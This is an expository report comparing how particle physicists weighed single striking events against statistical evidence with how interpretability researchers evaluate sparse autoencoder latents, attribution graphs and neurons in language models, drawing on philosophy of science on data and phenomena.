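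Edward Barboni compared 3,480 pairs of consecutive papers on the weak force and found that physicists stayed with the same type of detector 94% of the time. But in the 1970s electronic detectors became precise enough for computers to draw the tracks of particles. Richard Cook, reviewing Galison's book for American Scientist (1998), describes these pictures as built from thousands of measurements that mean nothing individually. In 1983 physicists used such pictures to announce the discovery of the W boson. According to Galison, this was the first time anyone had presented a single electronic record to other physicists as sufficient evidence.

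The historian Jeff Hughes, in the review symposium *What can particle physicists count on?* (1999), thought that Galison had exaggerated the division. Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini had already combined counters with a cloud chamber in 1932. Hughes also objected to treating cloud-chamber pictures as self-explanatory. In 1924 Blackett published famous photographs of nitrogen nuclei breaking up, but only eight of about 400,000 tracks showed it. Galison replied in *Author's Response* (1999) that he was explaining how such pictures came to count as evidence at all. That is a fair description of his book, but anyone deciding whether to believe the eight tracks still has to consider the rest. If tracks crossing by accident looked like a break-up once in every 50,000 tracks, we would expect eight from accidents alone.

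### Trading zones

In *Trading Zone*, Galison uses an idea from anthropology to explain how two groups of physicists can agree on a result even if they disagree about what proof looks like. Two peoples can agree on how to exchange goods even if the goods mean different things to each. They may also develop a pidgin, a simplified language for trade. Galison calls a place where scientists from different traditions cooperate this way a trading zone.

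His example is the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War. The physicists tried to design microwave equipment from the fundamental theory of electromagnetism, but the calculations were too complicated. The engineers' methods came from radio and telephones and did not work for microwaves. Over time the two groups developed a shared way of calculating, in which most of the concepts came from the physicists and the rules for combining them came from the engineers. On this view, members of the Gargamelle group could agree to publish without agreeing on which evidence justified publishing.

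### The background to a golden event

The philosopher Kent Staley argued in 1999 that the two traditions didn't need this kind of bridge because they already shared a form of argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that discoveries in both traditions rest on statistical arguments, even when physicists announce them from a single golden event. A photograph is persuasive only if an experiment of that size would be unlikely to produce one like it without the effect.

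The Gargamelle electron is a good test of whether one clear example can outweigh many weak ones. *The Rise of Particle Physics* (2025) gives its energy as 385 ± 100 MeV and its angle to the beam as 1.4 ± 1.4 degrees. If a neutrino knocks an electron forward with that energy, the electron must stay within about 3 degrees of the beam, so the measured angle fits. The main background came from electron neutrinos, which made up less than 1% of the beam. When one of these hits a nucleus, it can turn into an electron, and if nothing else leaves a visible track, the photograph looks the same. The Gargamelle group expected 0.03 ± 0.02 such events.

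If an experiment should produce b false events on average, the probability that it produces at least one is

1 − e⁻ᵇ

This is about 3% for b = 0.03 and about 5% for b = 0.05, the upper end of the estimate. If b had been 1, it would have been 63%, and the photograph would have looked just as clear but been almost no evidence for neutral currents.

A 3% chance is also much weaker evidence than the picture's fame suggests. Physicists looking for new particles had already decided that a 0.27% chance was too lenient, though they were searching many more places for a bump. *Lectures on EW Standard Model* (2017) states that one such event could prove unambiguously that neutral currents exist. The group was more cautious. According to *Fifty years of Yang-Mills Theories*, the group had found the electron by January 1973 but waited until July to publish it because of possible backgrounds. *Neutrino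 Interactions* (2008) points out that the discovery measurement used collisions with nuclei, although textbooks print the picture of the electron.

The two kinds of evidence had different weaknesses. Chance could not explain 102 events when only about ten were expected from neutrons, but critics doubted the simulation that predicted the ten. The single electron could more easily have been due to chance, but its estimated background didn't depend on how neutrons travel through steel, so a mistake in one estimate would not have undermined the other.

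Galison's book had already partly answered Staley. He accepted that image physicists could use statistics, but thought "it was by no means necessary for most applications", whereas a logic physicist could demonstrate nothing without them. This may well be right as history. Galison writes that the photograph of the electron first made many physicists believe in neutral currents, and probably few of them calculated the background themselves. But Staley better explains why their belief was justified. They would have found the picture just as striking if the expected background had been 1 event instead of 0.03, and they would have been wrong to rely on it. The figure of 0.03 also depends on the number of electron neutrinos in the beam, which nobody can learn from one photograph.

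### Clear cases in neural networks

Interpretability researchers also argue both from striking cases and from averages. Comparing them with Galison's two traditions is this report's own idea.

The best-known single case is the Golden Gate Bridge latent. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had 34 million latents. One latent responded strongly to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the SAE had learned only from text. When the researchers held this latent at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model said it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of this model for a day.

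The Golden Gate Bridge example is good evidence that Claude's activations contain a direction connected with the bridge in both words and pictures. An SAE trained on a random network might easily have a latent for the word "Golden", but it is much harder to see how it could have a single latent that responds to an English phrase, its Japanese translation and a photograph. The example is weaker evidence that the latent is one of the network's own units, because successful steering does not establish that. We can infer almost nothing from it about the other latents, about two thirds of which were never active.

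Attribution graphs, which trace how latents contributed to one answer, supply more detailed cases, such as the route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* estimates that the method gave the researchers a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and states that the published examples are successes. Including this estimate is more informative than presenting the examples alone. A logic physicist would still want to know how often the method produces an equally satisfying account that is false.

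Interventions help to answer this. In one, swapping "Texas" for "California" made Claude answer "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the graph were wrong and the swap produced a random state capital, it would produce the predicted one one time in fifty. But pushing a model towards California might make it say "Sacramento" whether or not it had used "Texas" to reach "Austin", so the real chance of a misleading success is probably much higher.

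The same paper went beyond a single case in its study of rhyming poems. In one poem, latents for "rabbit" were active before Claude began the line that ended in that word, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Knowing from this poem what to look for, the researchers then substituted other planned words in 25 poems. Claude ended the line with the new word about 70% of the time, which showed that the planning was not peculiar to the first poem.

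### Averages over many cases

Researchers who measure performance over many cases have generally reached less favourable conclusions about SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes that read SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks. The comparison included conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as few examples, wrong labels or texts unlike those used in training. SAE probes did better on some tasks, but with so many tasks, that would sometimes happen by luck.

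Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the available methods helped. For each task, they chose the most promising method using data kept apart from the final test, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Including SAE probes did not consistently improve results. The researchers also examined individual cases that seemed to favour SAEs, in which latents revealed wrong labels or a misleading pattern in a dataset. Simple methods without an SAE could reveal similar problems, so although the SAEs succeeded in these cases, their success was not evidence that an SAE was needed.

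*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with two parts. The first tests how well methods find circuits. Methods that use gradients to estimate the effects of patches were among the best, although a simpler method of this type had done badly on InterpBench's tiny networks. The second tests how well methods locate a variable, such as the order of two names, inside a network. A supervised search for directions did best, and SAE latents did no better than the network's individual activations.

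*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested the kind of steering that made the Golden Gate latent famous. The researchers took hundreds of concepts from the labels of SAE latents in Google's Gemma 2 models, then tried to make the models write about each concept while still following an instruction. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89, steering along differences in average activations about 0.24, and steering with SAE latents about 0.17.

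But some cases can be good even when the average is low, which is the image physicist's complaint about counters. Suppose that 30% of latents steer well and score 0.5, and the other 70% score 0.02. The average is only 0.16, though nearly a third of the latents are useful. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found something like this. Some latents mainly respond to a concept in the input, others mainly affect the output, and few do both well. AxBench had matched latents to concepts using labels that describe what the latents respond to. When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with little effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold, and SAEs became competitive with supervised methods. By 2026, defenders of SAEs were reporting that SAEs could win the comparison.

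Like Fermilab's muon trigger, AxBench's rule for choosing what to measure excluded many of the cases in which the effect was strongest. If that was a mistake, keeping the best of many latents would correct it, but this carries its own risk. Anyone who does it has to test the chosen latents again on new prompts and give the rival methods a similar number of attempts.

Averages also measure only what someone has decided to score. The physicist Luis Alvarez kept people reading the photographs in his bubble-chamber laboratory, partly because he thought machines were worse at noticing the unexpected. A benchmark for steering would not have led anyone to look for planning in poems.

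### What would make a case golden?

Staley's argument suggests what a researcher would need to report alongside a striking case. Let N be the number of candidates she could have chosen from, including latents, layers and prompts, and let q be the probability that a candidate would look equally clear if the claim about it were false. The expected number of false golden cases is then

b = N × q

To match the Gargamelle electron, b should be about 0.03. With 34 million latents, q would have to be about one in a billion.

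Measuring such a small rate on a null model would take a great deal of work. If she trained an equally large SAE on a random network and found no latent as clear as her best one, she could conclude only that b is probably below 3, because even if b were 3 she would find none about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that b is below 0.03, she would need to train a hundred such SAEs and find no equally clear latent in any of them. The Gargamelle physicists had an easier task, because they could calculate their background from what they knew about the beam.

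She can do better by choosing the latent first and then testing it on evidence that played no part in the choice. Suppose she picks the Golden Gate latent using only English text, and predicts that it will respond to photographs of that bridge but not of other red bridges. She is now testing only one candidate, so N is 1. If a false candidate would pass 3% of the time, b is 0.03. Templeton and colleagues' photographs come close to such a test, since the SAE had not been trained on images. But they would count fully only if the researchers had chosen the latent before seeing how it responded to photographs.

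For attribution graphs, she could shuffle the latents' labels in copies of real graphs, mix the copies with the originals, and give them all to colleagues who don't know which are which. Suppose they find 25 of 100 real graphs satisfying, and 1 of 100 shuffled ones. Then few of the 25 would be satisfying just because readers can make sense of any set of labels. If they instead found 15 of the shuffled graphs satisfying, a published example would need much more support from interventions. This check would not detect a graph whose labels are right but whose arrows are wrong.

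Passing such a test would be good evidence for a claim about that one latent, just as one electron could show that neutral currents exist. To claim that an SAE's latents usually correspond to features, a researcher would have to run the same test on a random sample of them and report how many failed.

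## Do dictionary features belong to the network or to the method?

A latent can pass every test on new texts and still have no counterpart in a dictionary twice the size. A researcher who trains both dictionaries has to decide whether the latent is evidence about the network or only about the first dictionary. The distinction philosophers of science draw between data and phenomena helps here.

James Bogen and James Woodward introduced the distinction between data and phenomena in a 1988 paper. Data are the records an apparatus produces, and phenomena are the stable effects that scientists infer from them. Their simplest example is the melting point of lead, which is about 327.5 °C. A chemist who melts five samples might read 327.1, 327.9, 327.3, 327.8 and 327.4. The average is 327.5, though none of the readings is. Each reading depends partly on the lead and partly on the thermometer, the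 purity of the sample and how carefully she looked. To infer the melting point from these readings, she has to assume, for instance, that her errors are as often too high as too low.

Bogen and Woodward argued that scientific theories explain phenomena but mostly do not explain data. A theory of metals should explain why lead melts at the temperature it does, but it need not explain why the third reading was 327.3. In the Gargamelle experiment, another of their examples, the photographs were the data and the weak neutral current was the phenomenon.

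### Who decides which pattern is the phenomenon?

In 1997 the philosopher James McAllister objected that any data set contains many patterns. One can describe the chemist's readings as a constant 327.5 with errors of up to 0.4. But the readings go low, high, low, high, low, so one can also describe them as alternating between about 327.3 and 327.9, which fits better because the errors are less than 0.2. McAllister concluded that the data do not determine which pattern is the phenomenon, and that investigators choose it.

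Bruce Glymour doubted in 2000 that the distinction between data and phenomena adds anything. Statisticians already distinguish a sample from the population it comes from, and he thought "data" and "phenomena" were only new names for these.

Woodward replied that scientists find phenomena by relying on what they know about the causes of the readings, not by looking for patterns in the data. If the chemist had used two thermometers in turn, she would suspect that they caused the alternation, and she could check by swapping them. Knowledge of causes also helps answer Glymour. If her only thermometer reads one degree too high, the average of an unlimited number of readings will be 328.5. That figure is correct for the population of readings but not for the melting point of lead, which is 327.5.

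These replies seem right for lead, because chemists know a lot about thermometers. McAllister's objection is stronger where people know less about what causes the readings.

The application of this distinction to neural networks is this report's own. A latent's activations on a set of texts are data, and they depend on the dictionary size, the seed, the training texts and the SAE's design as well as on the network. The claim that the network represents a concept is about a phenomenon, and inferring it from the activations requires taking those other factors into account.

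### Larger dictionaries

People who hoped that SAEs would find the network's own units expected larger dictionaries to get closer to a final list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call the units on such a list canonical, meaning that they are unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (none is made of smaller parts).

Researchers already knew that latents split as dictionaries grow. In a 2023 study by Anthropic, one latent responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three latents in its place, for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting alone doesn't rule out canonical units, since a larger dictionary may show the same things in finer detail, as a more detailed map shows the streets within a town.

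To find out whether larger dictionaries only add detail, Leask and colleagues invented a method called stitching. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already had the information, and adding the latent duplicates it. For example, if the smaller SAE correctly returns a strength of 5 in some direction and the new latent adds another 5, the reconstruction is wrong by 5. Leask and colleagues call such latents reconstruction latents, and can swap them in for their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of adding them.

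Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. They found that larger SAEs contain both finer versions of a smaller SAE's latents and novel latents that capture information the smaller one missed. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and the nearest direction in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On texts where this latent was active, the smallest SAE's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the SAE that had the latent. The smallest SAE was therefore incomplete as well as coarse. The exact number of novel latents is less certain, because Leask and colleagues sorted latents by similarity, using a threshold they chose after exploring the results (0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2).

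Some latents in the larger SAEs closely matched several latents in a smaller one, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a network represents the language of a text and its subject along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a text in French about law has strength 1 on each. Two separate latents reproduce it with a total strength of 2. A single latent for French law, pointing halfway between them, needs a strength of only 1.41. With three languages and three subjects, the network has six features and six latents are enough to describe every text, but a dictionary with room for nine can lower its penalty by learning every combination.

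Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on another SAE's dictionary. It rewrites each latent's direction as a sum of a few directions from a smaller dictionary, whose entries they call meta-latents. They applied a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents to an SAE with 49,152 latents, and it used about four meta-latents for each latent. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy and German, among others. It split a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

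A language model given only descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so the parts are informative. But the meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so these decompositions miss nearly half of what distinguishes the latents. A meta-SAE is also an SAE, with the same penalty, and it too can divide things in more than one way. Its parts closely resemble the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. This supports the idea that large dictionaries combine what small ones list separately, but it does not show that the smaller entries belong to the network, since an entry such as "scientist" may itself be divisible into parts.

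Leask and colleagues conclude that making a dictionary larger is unlikely to produce canonical units, but they do not claim that no such units exist. They studied two language models and no very large SAEs.

### When a latent stays silent

Besides splitting, larger dictionaries have a less visible problem, which David Chanin and colleagues named absorption in 2024. They studied latents that seem to detect a word's first letter. One was active on words beginning with S, but not on "short", which activated a separate latent of its own. Because the direction of that latent already includes part of the S direction, activating the general latent as well would only add to the sparsity penalty.

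Someone who looked at the texts on which the general latent is most active would see only S words and no sign of a problem. The label fits those words, but it misleads about the S words on which the latent is inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude from splitting and absorption that an inactive latent does not show that the information is absent. If a latent for harmful requests is inactive, the request may still be harmful, and the network may still represent it as harmful through a more specific latent.

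In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often latents miss cases like these. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it to write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They did not give the language model a label for the latent, so a bad label could not affect the result.

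In an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested latents scored at least 0.9 on a standard measure of how well a label predicts a latent's activity. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Tian and colleagues describe this as many interpretable latents with poor sensitivity, but 82 is only about 6% of the 1,347. People who compared the missed passages with the originals, without knowing which were which, rated 79% of the missed passages indistinguishable. They gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate the latent, so the failures mostly do not come from badly written passages. A latent might still respond to some distinction that the raters didn't notice.

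Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in seven SAE designs. But they had to discard latents that were too rare to test or that stopped responding when they shortened the passages. They discarded 79% of latents in the largest SAEs, compared with 51% at a width of about 65,000, so the comparison is between two selected groups. The discarded latents were probably more erratic, in which case the true decline would be steeper.

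What a neuron appears to mean also depends on which texts a researcher looks at. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences in one collection of text often shared an obvious theme, but its top sentences in another collection could share a different, equally obvious one. Each collection covered only a narrow part of English, and readers had mistaken a pattern in that part for the meaning of the neuron. This is close to McAllister's view, but it also supports Woodward, because changing the collection showed which patterns depended on the choice of texts.

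### Is there anything to be right about?

Few of the people who have written on the question have responded to all this by giving up the idea that a network has features of its own. In a 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis, Lewis Smith accepted that networks represent many things as directions but doubted that they represent everything that way. In a comment on the essay, he pointed out that the idea that features are directions is usually combined with the idea that people can understand them, but neither depends on the other. A network might store familiar concepts in a more complicated format than a direction, or compute with directions that mean nothing to a person. If either is common, no dictionary, however large, will list everything the network represents in terms people understand.

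Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more confident that there is something to find. They compare features to subatomic particles, unseen entities that researchers have to posit to explain what they observe. Networks often give good answers on inputs that were not in their training data, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi attribute this to structure that the networks have learned from the world. The reasoning resembles the cosmic-accident defence of scientific realism, also called the no-miracles argument, because a network's success on new inputs would be an accident if it had only memorised its training examples.

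They also define what it would take to explain a network correctly. An explanation can match the network's outputs but reach them by different steps, so they call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at every layer.

This is a good reason to believe that networks contain structure, but it doesn't favour one dictionary over another. In the small dictionary used earlier, 5 times d₃ gives the same activations as 3 times d₁ plus 4 times d₂, so the two descriptions are equally faithful at that layer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could accept this, because they don't commit to the kind of features that SAEs are designed to find.

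Structuralists in the philosophy of science take a middle position: science can be right about relations even when it is wrong about the things related. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) distinguishes structural realists, who think that science discovers structures that exist independently, from structural idealists, who think that people impose structures in order to organise and predict. Culcu classified three of five machine learning papers as idealist and none as realist. Only one person classified the papers and none of them is about SAEs, so this is hardly evidence about interpretability researchers. But the structuralist idea fits some of the results on seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable latents changed from seed to seed, while the region they covered stayed much the same.

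A pragmatist would choose whichever dictionary serves the purpose, as Leask and colleagues recommend and as Williams and colleagues would probably agree. Someone studying how a model handles encoded data may want three latents for base64, while someone filtering it out may want one. This is sensible advice about choosing units, but a pragmatist still has to distinguish data from phenomena, because a filter that works only with one seed or one collection of texts fails by the pragmatist's own standard.

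### Were the neurons legible all along?

If dictionaries are so changeable, one could go back to studying neurons, which do not have to be learned by a separate method. Each layer of a language model contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block with thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a number and passes it through a fixed curve. Neurons are part of the network's design, so they cannot be artifacts of an SAE. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things.

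The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. *what are polysemantic neurons* describes how researchers tested whether such a neuron detects something cats and cars share. If it detected sleekness, for instance, snakes and ferrets should activate it too. The researchers generated many images that strongly activated neurons of this kind and found only cats and cars.

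In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who helped discover these examples, announced that he and others had misread them. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. Like the two descriptions of the chemist's readings, "cats or cars" and "V shape" are two patterns in the same data, and a test can separate them. If Cammarata is right, V shapes in other objects should also activate the neuron, provided the network handles them in the same way.

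Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, extends the argument to whole networks. He retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He attributes the remaining oddities mostly to neurons that grow by small steps. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

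Cammarata's figure differs sharply from earlier ones. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a study in which GPT-4 wrote adequate short explanations for only 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Some of the difference must come from the measure, because that study counted an explanation as adequate only if it captured more than half of the variance in a neuron's activity, whereas Cammarata asks whether the neuron has one main job. He acknowledges that his figure depends on how far into a neuron's weak activations one looks and on what counts as one thing, and he calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

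A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each word to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the active experts' neuron activations, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons. Given a neuron's description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The second model could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens of ordinary text.

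The second result is more impressive, because a description that only summarised the examples would be unlikely to lead to stronger examples. The 95% figure is for distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text, which is easy. If a neuron detects the state of Colorado, almost any description that mentions American places will pass. When Lamsiyah and colleagues assess labels for latents, they ask for harder cases, such as texts that closely resemble the right ones but should not activate the latent. The same standard is reasonable for neurons. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

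The first replies appeared within weeks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results came from, and whether they would hold for gibberish, malicious prompts or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. These are obvious questions after Bolukbasi's experience with BERT, and explanations that hold on unusual inputs are the most useful for safety research.

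inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the removal test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word, but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest model and the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the words before the neurons received them. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

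These numbers bear on how hard it would be to follow everything a model does when it processes one word. They don't show that any of the 286,000 neurons is hard to describe, so they don't count against the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to study separately. Other critics object more to the optimism than to the measurements. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings.

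SAEs could still be useful even if Cammarata is right about neurons. Linsefors (2026) expects networks to use superposition to pack extra features into the running total to which each layer adds its output, but not into the neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*). She argues that compression is needed more in the running total, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Leask and colleagues trained their SAEs on that running total, which has no built-in units corresponding to neurons.

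The dispute has also extended the question to neurons without settling it. A neuron belongs to the network, but researchers infer that it "has one main job" from its activations on texts they chose, using a threshold they chose. Neurons even undergo something like splitting. When Cammarata trained larger versions of InceptionV1, several neurons for particular kinds of car replaced a single car neuron. But those versions are separate networks, each of which may really divide cars differently, whereas a latent splits while the network stays the same.

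### What has to stay fixed

Bogen and Woodward expected a phenomenon to be detectable by a variety of procedures. A chemist can change the furnace, the thermometer and the size of the sample, and her readings will change, but the melting point she infers should not. A researcher with an SAE can change the dictionary's size, the seed, the training texts and the SAE's design. Her claims about the network should hold across all four changes, but requiring every latent to reappear would be too strict, because latents are data, like the chemist's readings.

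Take the claim that a network marks words that begin with S. Let w be a direction of length 1 along which it does so, which she might get from a probe. Each latent contributes its strength times the part of its direction that lies along w, so a dictionary's total reading for S is

r = z₁(d₁·w) + z₂(d₂·w) + … + zₘ(dₘ·w)

Suppose a small dictionary has a latent for S that points exactly along w and has strength 2 on both "snake" and "short", so the reading is 2 for each word. In a larger dictionary, the S latent still has strength 2 on "snake" but has strength 0 on "short", where a separate latent for that word has strength 4. If this second latent has a component of 0.5 along w, the reading for "short" is still 4 × 0.5 = 2. The change of dictionary therefore undermines the claim that the S latent is the network's unit for the letter, but not the claim that the network marks the letter.

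The effect of an intervention should stay fixed as well. If weakening the S reading makes the model misspell "short" with one dictionary, it should do so with the other. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that makes such comparisons fairer:

new activations = x + Σⱼ (new zⱼ − old zⱼ) dⱼ

This changes only the chosen latents and keeps whatever the SAE failed to reproduce. If the researcher used the SAE's copy of x instead, the smaller dictionary would do more damage simply because it copies x less accurately.

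A researcher needs some judgement when a reading depends on a dictionary's training text or design. If the reading appears in dictionaries trained on news but not in ones trained on computer code, she may still have found something real, provided she limits her claim to news. If it appears only in dictionaries designed to find single directions, the phenomenon may have another shape. For the days of the week, different designs could return quite different latents, but the order of the days around the circle should be the same in all of them.

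This criterion is easy to satisfy dishonestly. With enough latents to choose from, some weighted sum will match almost any property, so a researcher has to choose the rule for combining them on one set of words and test it on another. The reading could also be stable because of the texts, as with the latents for a random network, so she should repeat the procedure on a random network. She also needs a direction w, or some other independent way of specifying what the reading is for. This requirement removes much of the SAE's advantage of finding things that nobody thought to look for.

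Claims about units are harder to support, because the latent itself has to recur across dictionaries. Some latents do. Leask and colleagues show a pair from their two smallest dictionaries that have a similarity of 0.99 and respond strongly to the same texts. The evidence for the Einstein latent is weaker. If smaller dictionaries can separate Einstein from other physicists by adding the latents for "scientist", "German" and "famous", the researcher can say that the network makes the distinction. To say that it has a single feature for Einstein, she would also have to show that later layers respond to the combination in a way that the separate parts don't explain.

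## Why is complete access to a network not enough to understand it?

A microscopist can't see the dots in a platelet without an instrument, so she needs grounds for trusting what it shows. Someone who studies a neural network, by contrast, can read every parameter and activation without error and still not know what the network is doing.

Cammarata gives an example from his own work. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image-recognition network where the car feature seemed to spread into a set of neurons that detect dogs. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, and the circuit became the original illustration of superposition. He now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons. One of his two interpretations must be wrong, but the mistake didn't come from a faulty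 measurement.

A tool for reading networks therefore has to put numbers that researchers already have into terms a person can use, whereas a microscope has to detect things that are out of sight. The tool's artifacts are misleading descriptions rather than false readings. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the field's goal to a very precise MRI that "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Researchers can already record every unit at every moment, which an MRI can't do, but they lack a way to interpret the recordings.

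### What full access removes

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah listed the ways his work is easier than a neuroscientist's. A neuroscientist can record only some of a brain's neurons, for a limited number of stimuli. Olah can record every neuron in a network for millions of images, without noise, and can return to exactly the same neurons if he needs more data. He can also look up the strength of every connection, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not show how strong its connections are.

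A researcher studying a neural network can also switch off any neuron or edit a single connection. To find out what a neuron detects, he can start with an image of random noise and adjust it until it strongly activates the neuron. If the resulting image shows only an ear, the neuron probably detects ears and not whole dogs' heads. Everyone can study the same network, whereas each brain is different and a neuroscientist soon loses access to the neurons she has studied.

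These advantages remove several problems that other experimenters face. For example, nobody needs a second instrument to confirm that an activation is 0.7. But a researcher with full access must still decide which texts to run and which activations to group together, and judge what an exact intervention has shown. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) made the similar point to neuroscientists that we can know every connection in an artificial network, the rule that trained it and every example it learned from, and still have to work out what it would mean to understand how it computes.

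### A processor with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understood. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical one. The 6502 has 3,510 transistors, and others had already mapped every connection from photographs of it, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's equivalent of an animal's behaviours.

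*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* first removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others had no effect. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game. Those transistors belong to simple parts, such as adders, that have no special connection with any game, but a careless experimenter might conclude that one of them was a *Donkey Kong* transistor.

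Next they compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, as a neuron in the visual system might be, but none of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. They also used a statistical method that infers influence from whether activity in one area helps to predict later activity in another. It found some real connections, but in *Pitfall* it missed that the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, influences the other registers. Finally, they summarised the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. Two followed the processor's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them does not explain how the processor works.

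None of these methods produced the explanation that engineering students learn, which is that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in registers, and fetches the next one. Jonas and Kording could tell that the methods had failed because they already knew this explanation.

The test was harsh in one respect, because Jonas and Kording simulated only the start of each game. They acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. Circuit researchers try to isolate a single operation by choosing a narrow task. A neural network is harder to understand than a processor in another respect, because nobody designed its parts and no textbook exists to check an explanation against. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed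 artificial networks as a testing ground for neuroscientists' tools. These networks resemble brains more than a processor does, but they supply complete data without a known answer unless someone has built one in.

### Opacity and transparency

Writing about computer simulations in 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know every part of it that matters to what she can learn from it. The process is essentially opaque if someone like her could never know all those parts. A language model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion multiplications for each word. Checking one per second without a break would take her about 250 years, and she would then know that the arithmetic was right but not why it led to "Paris".

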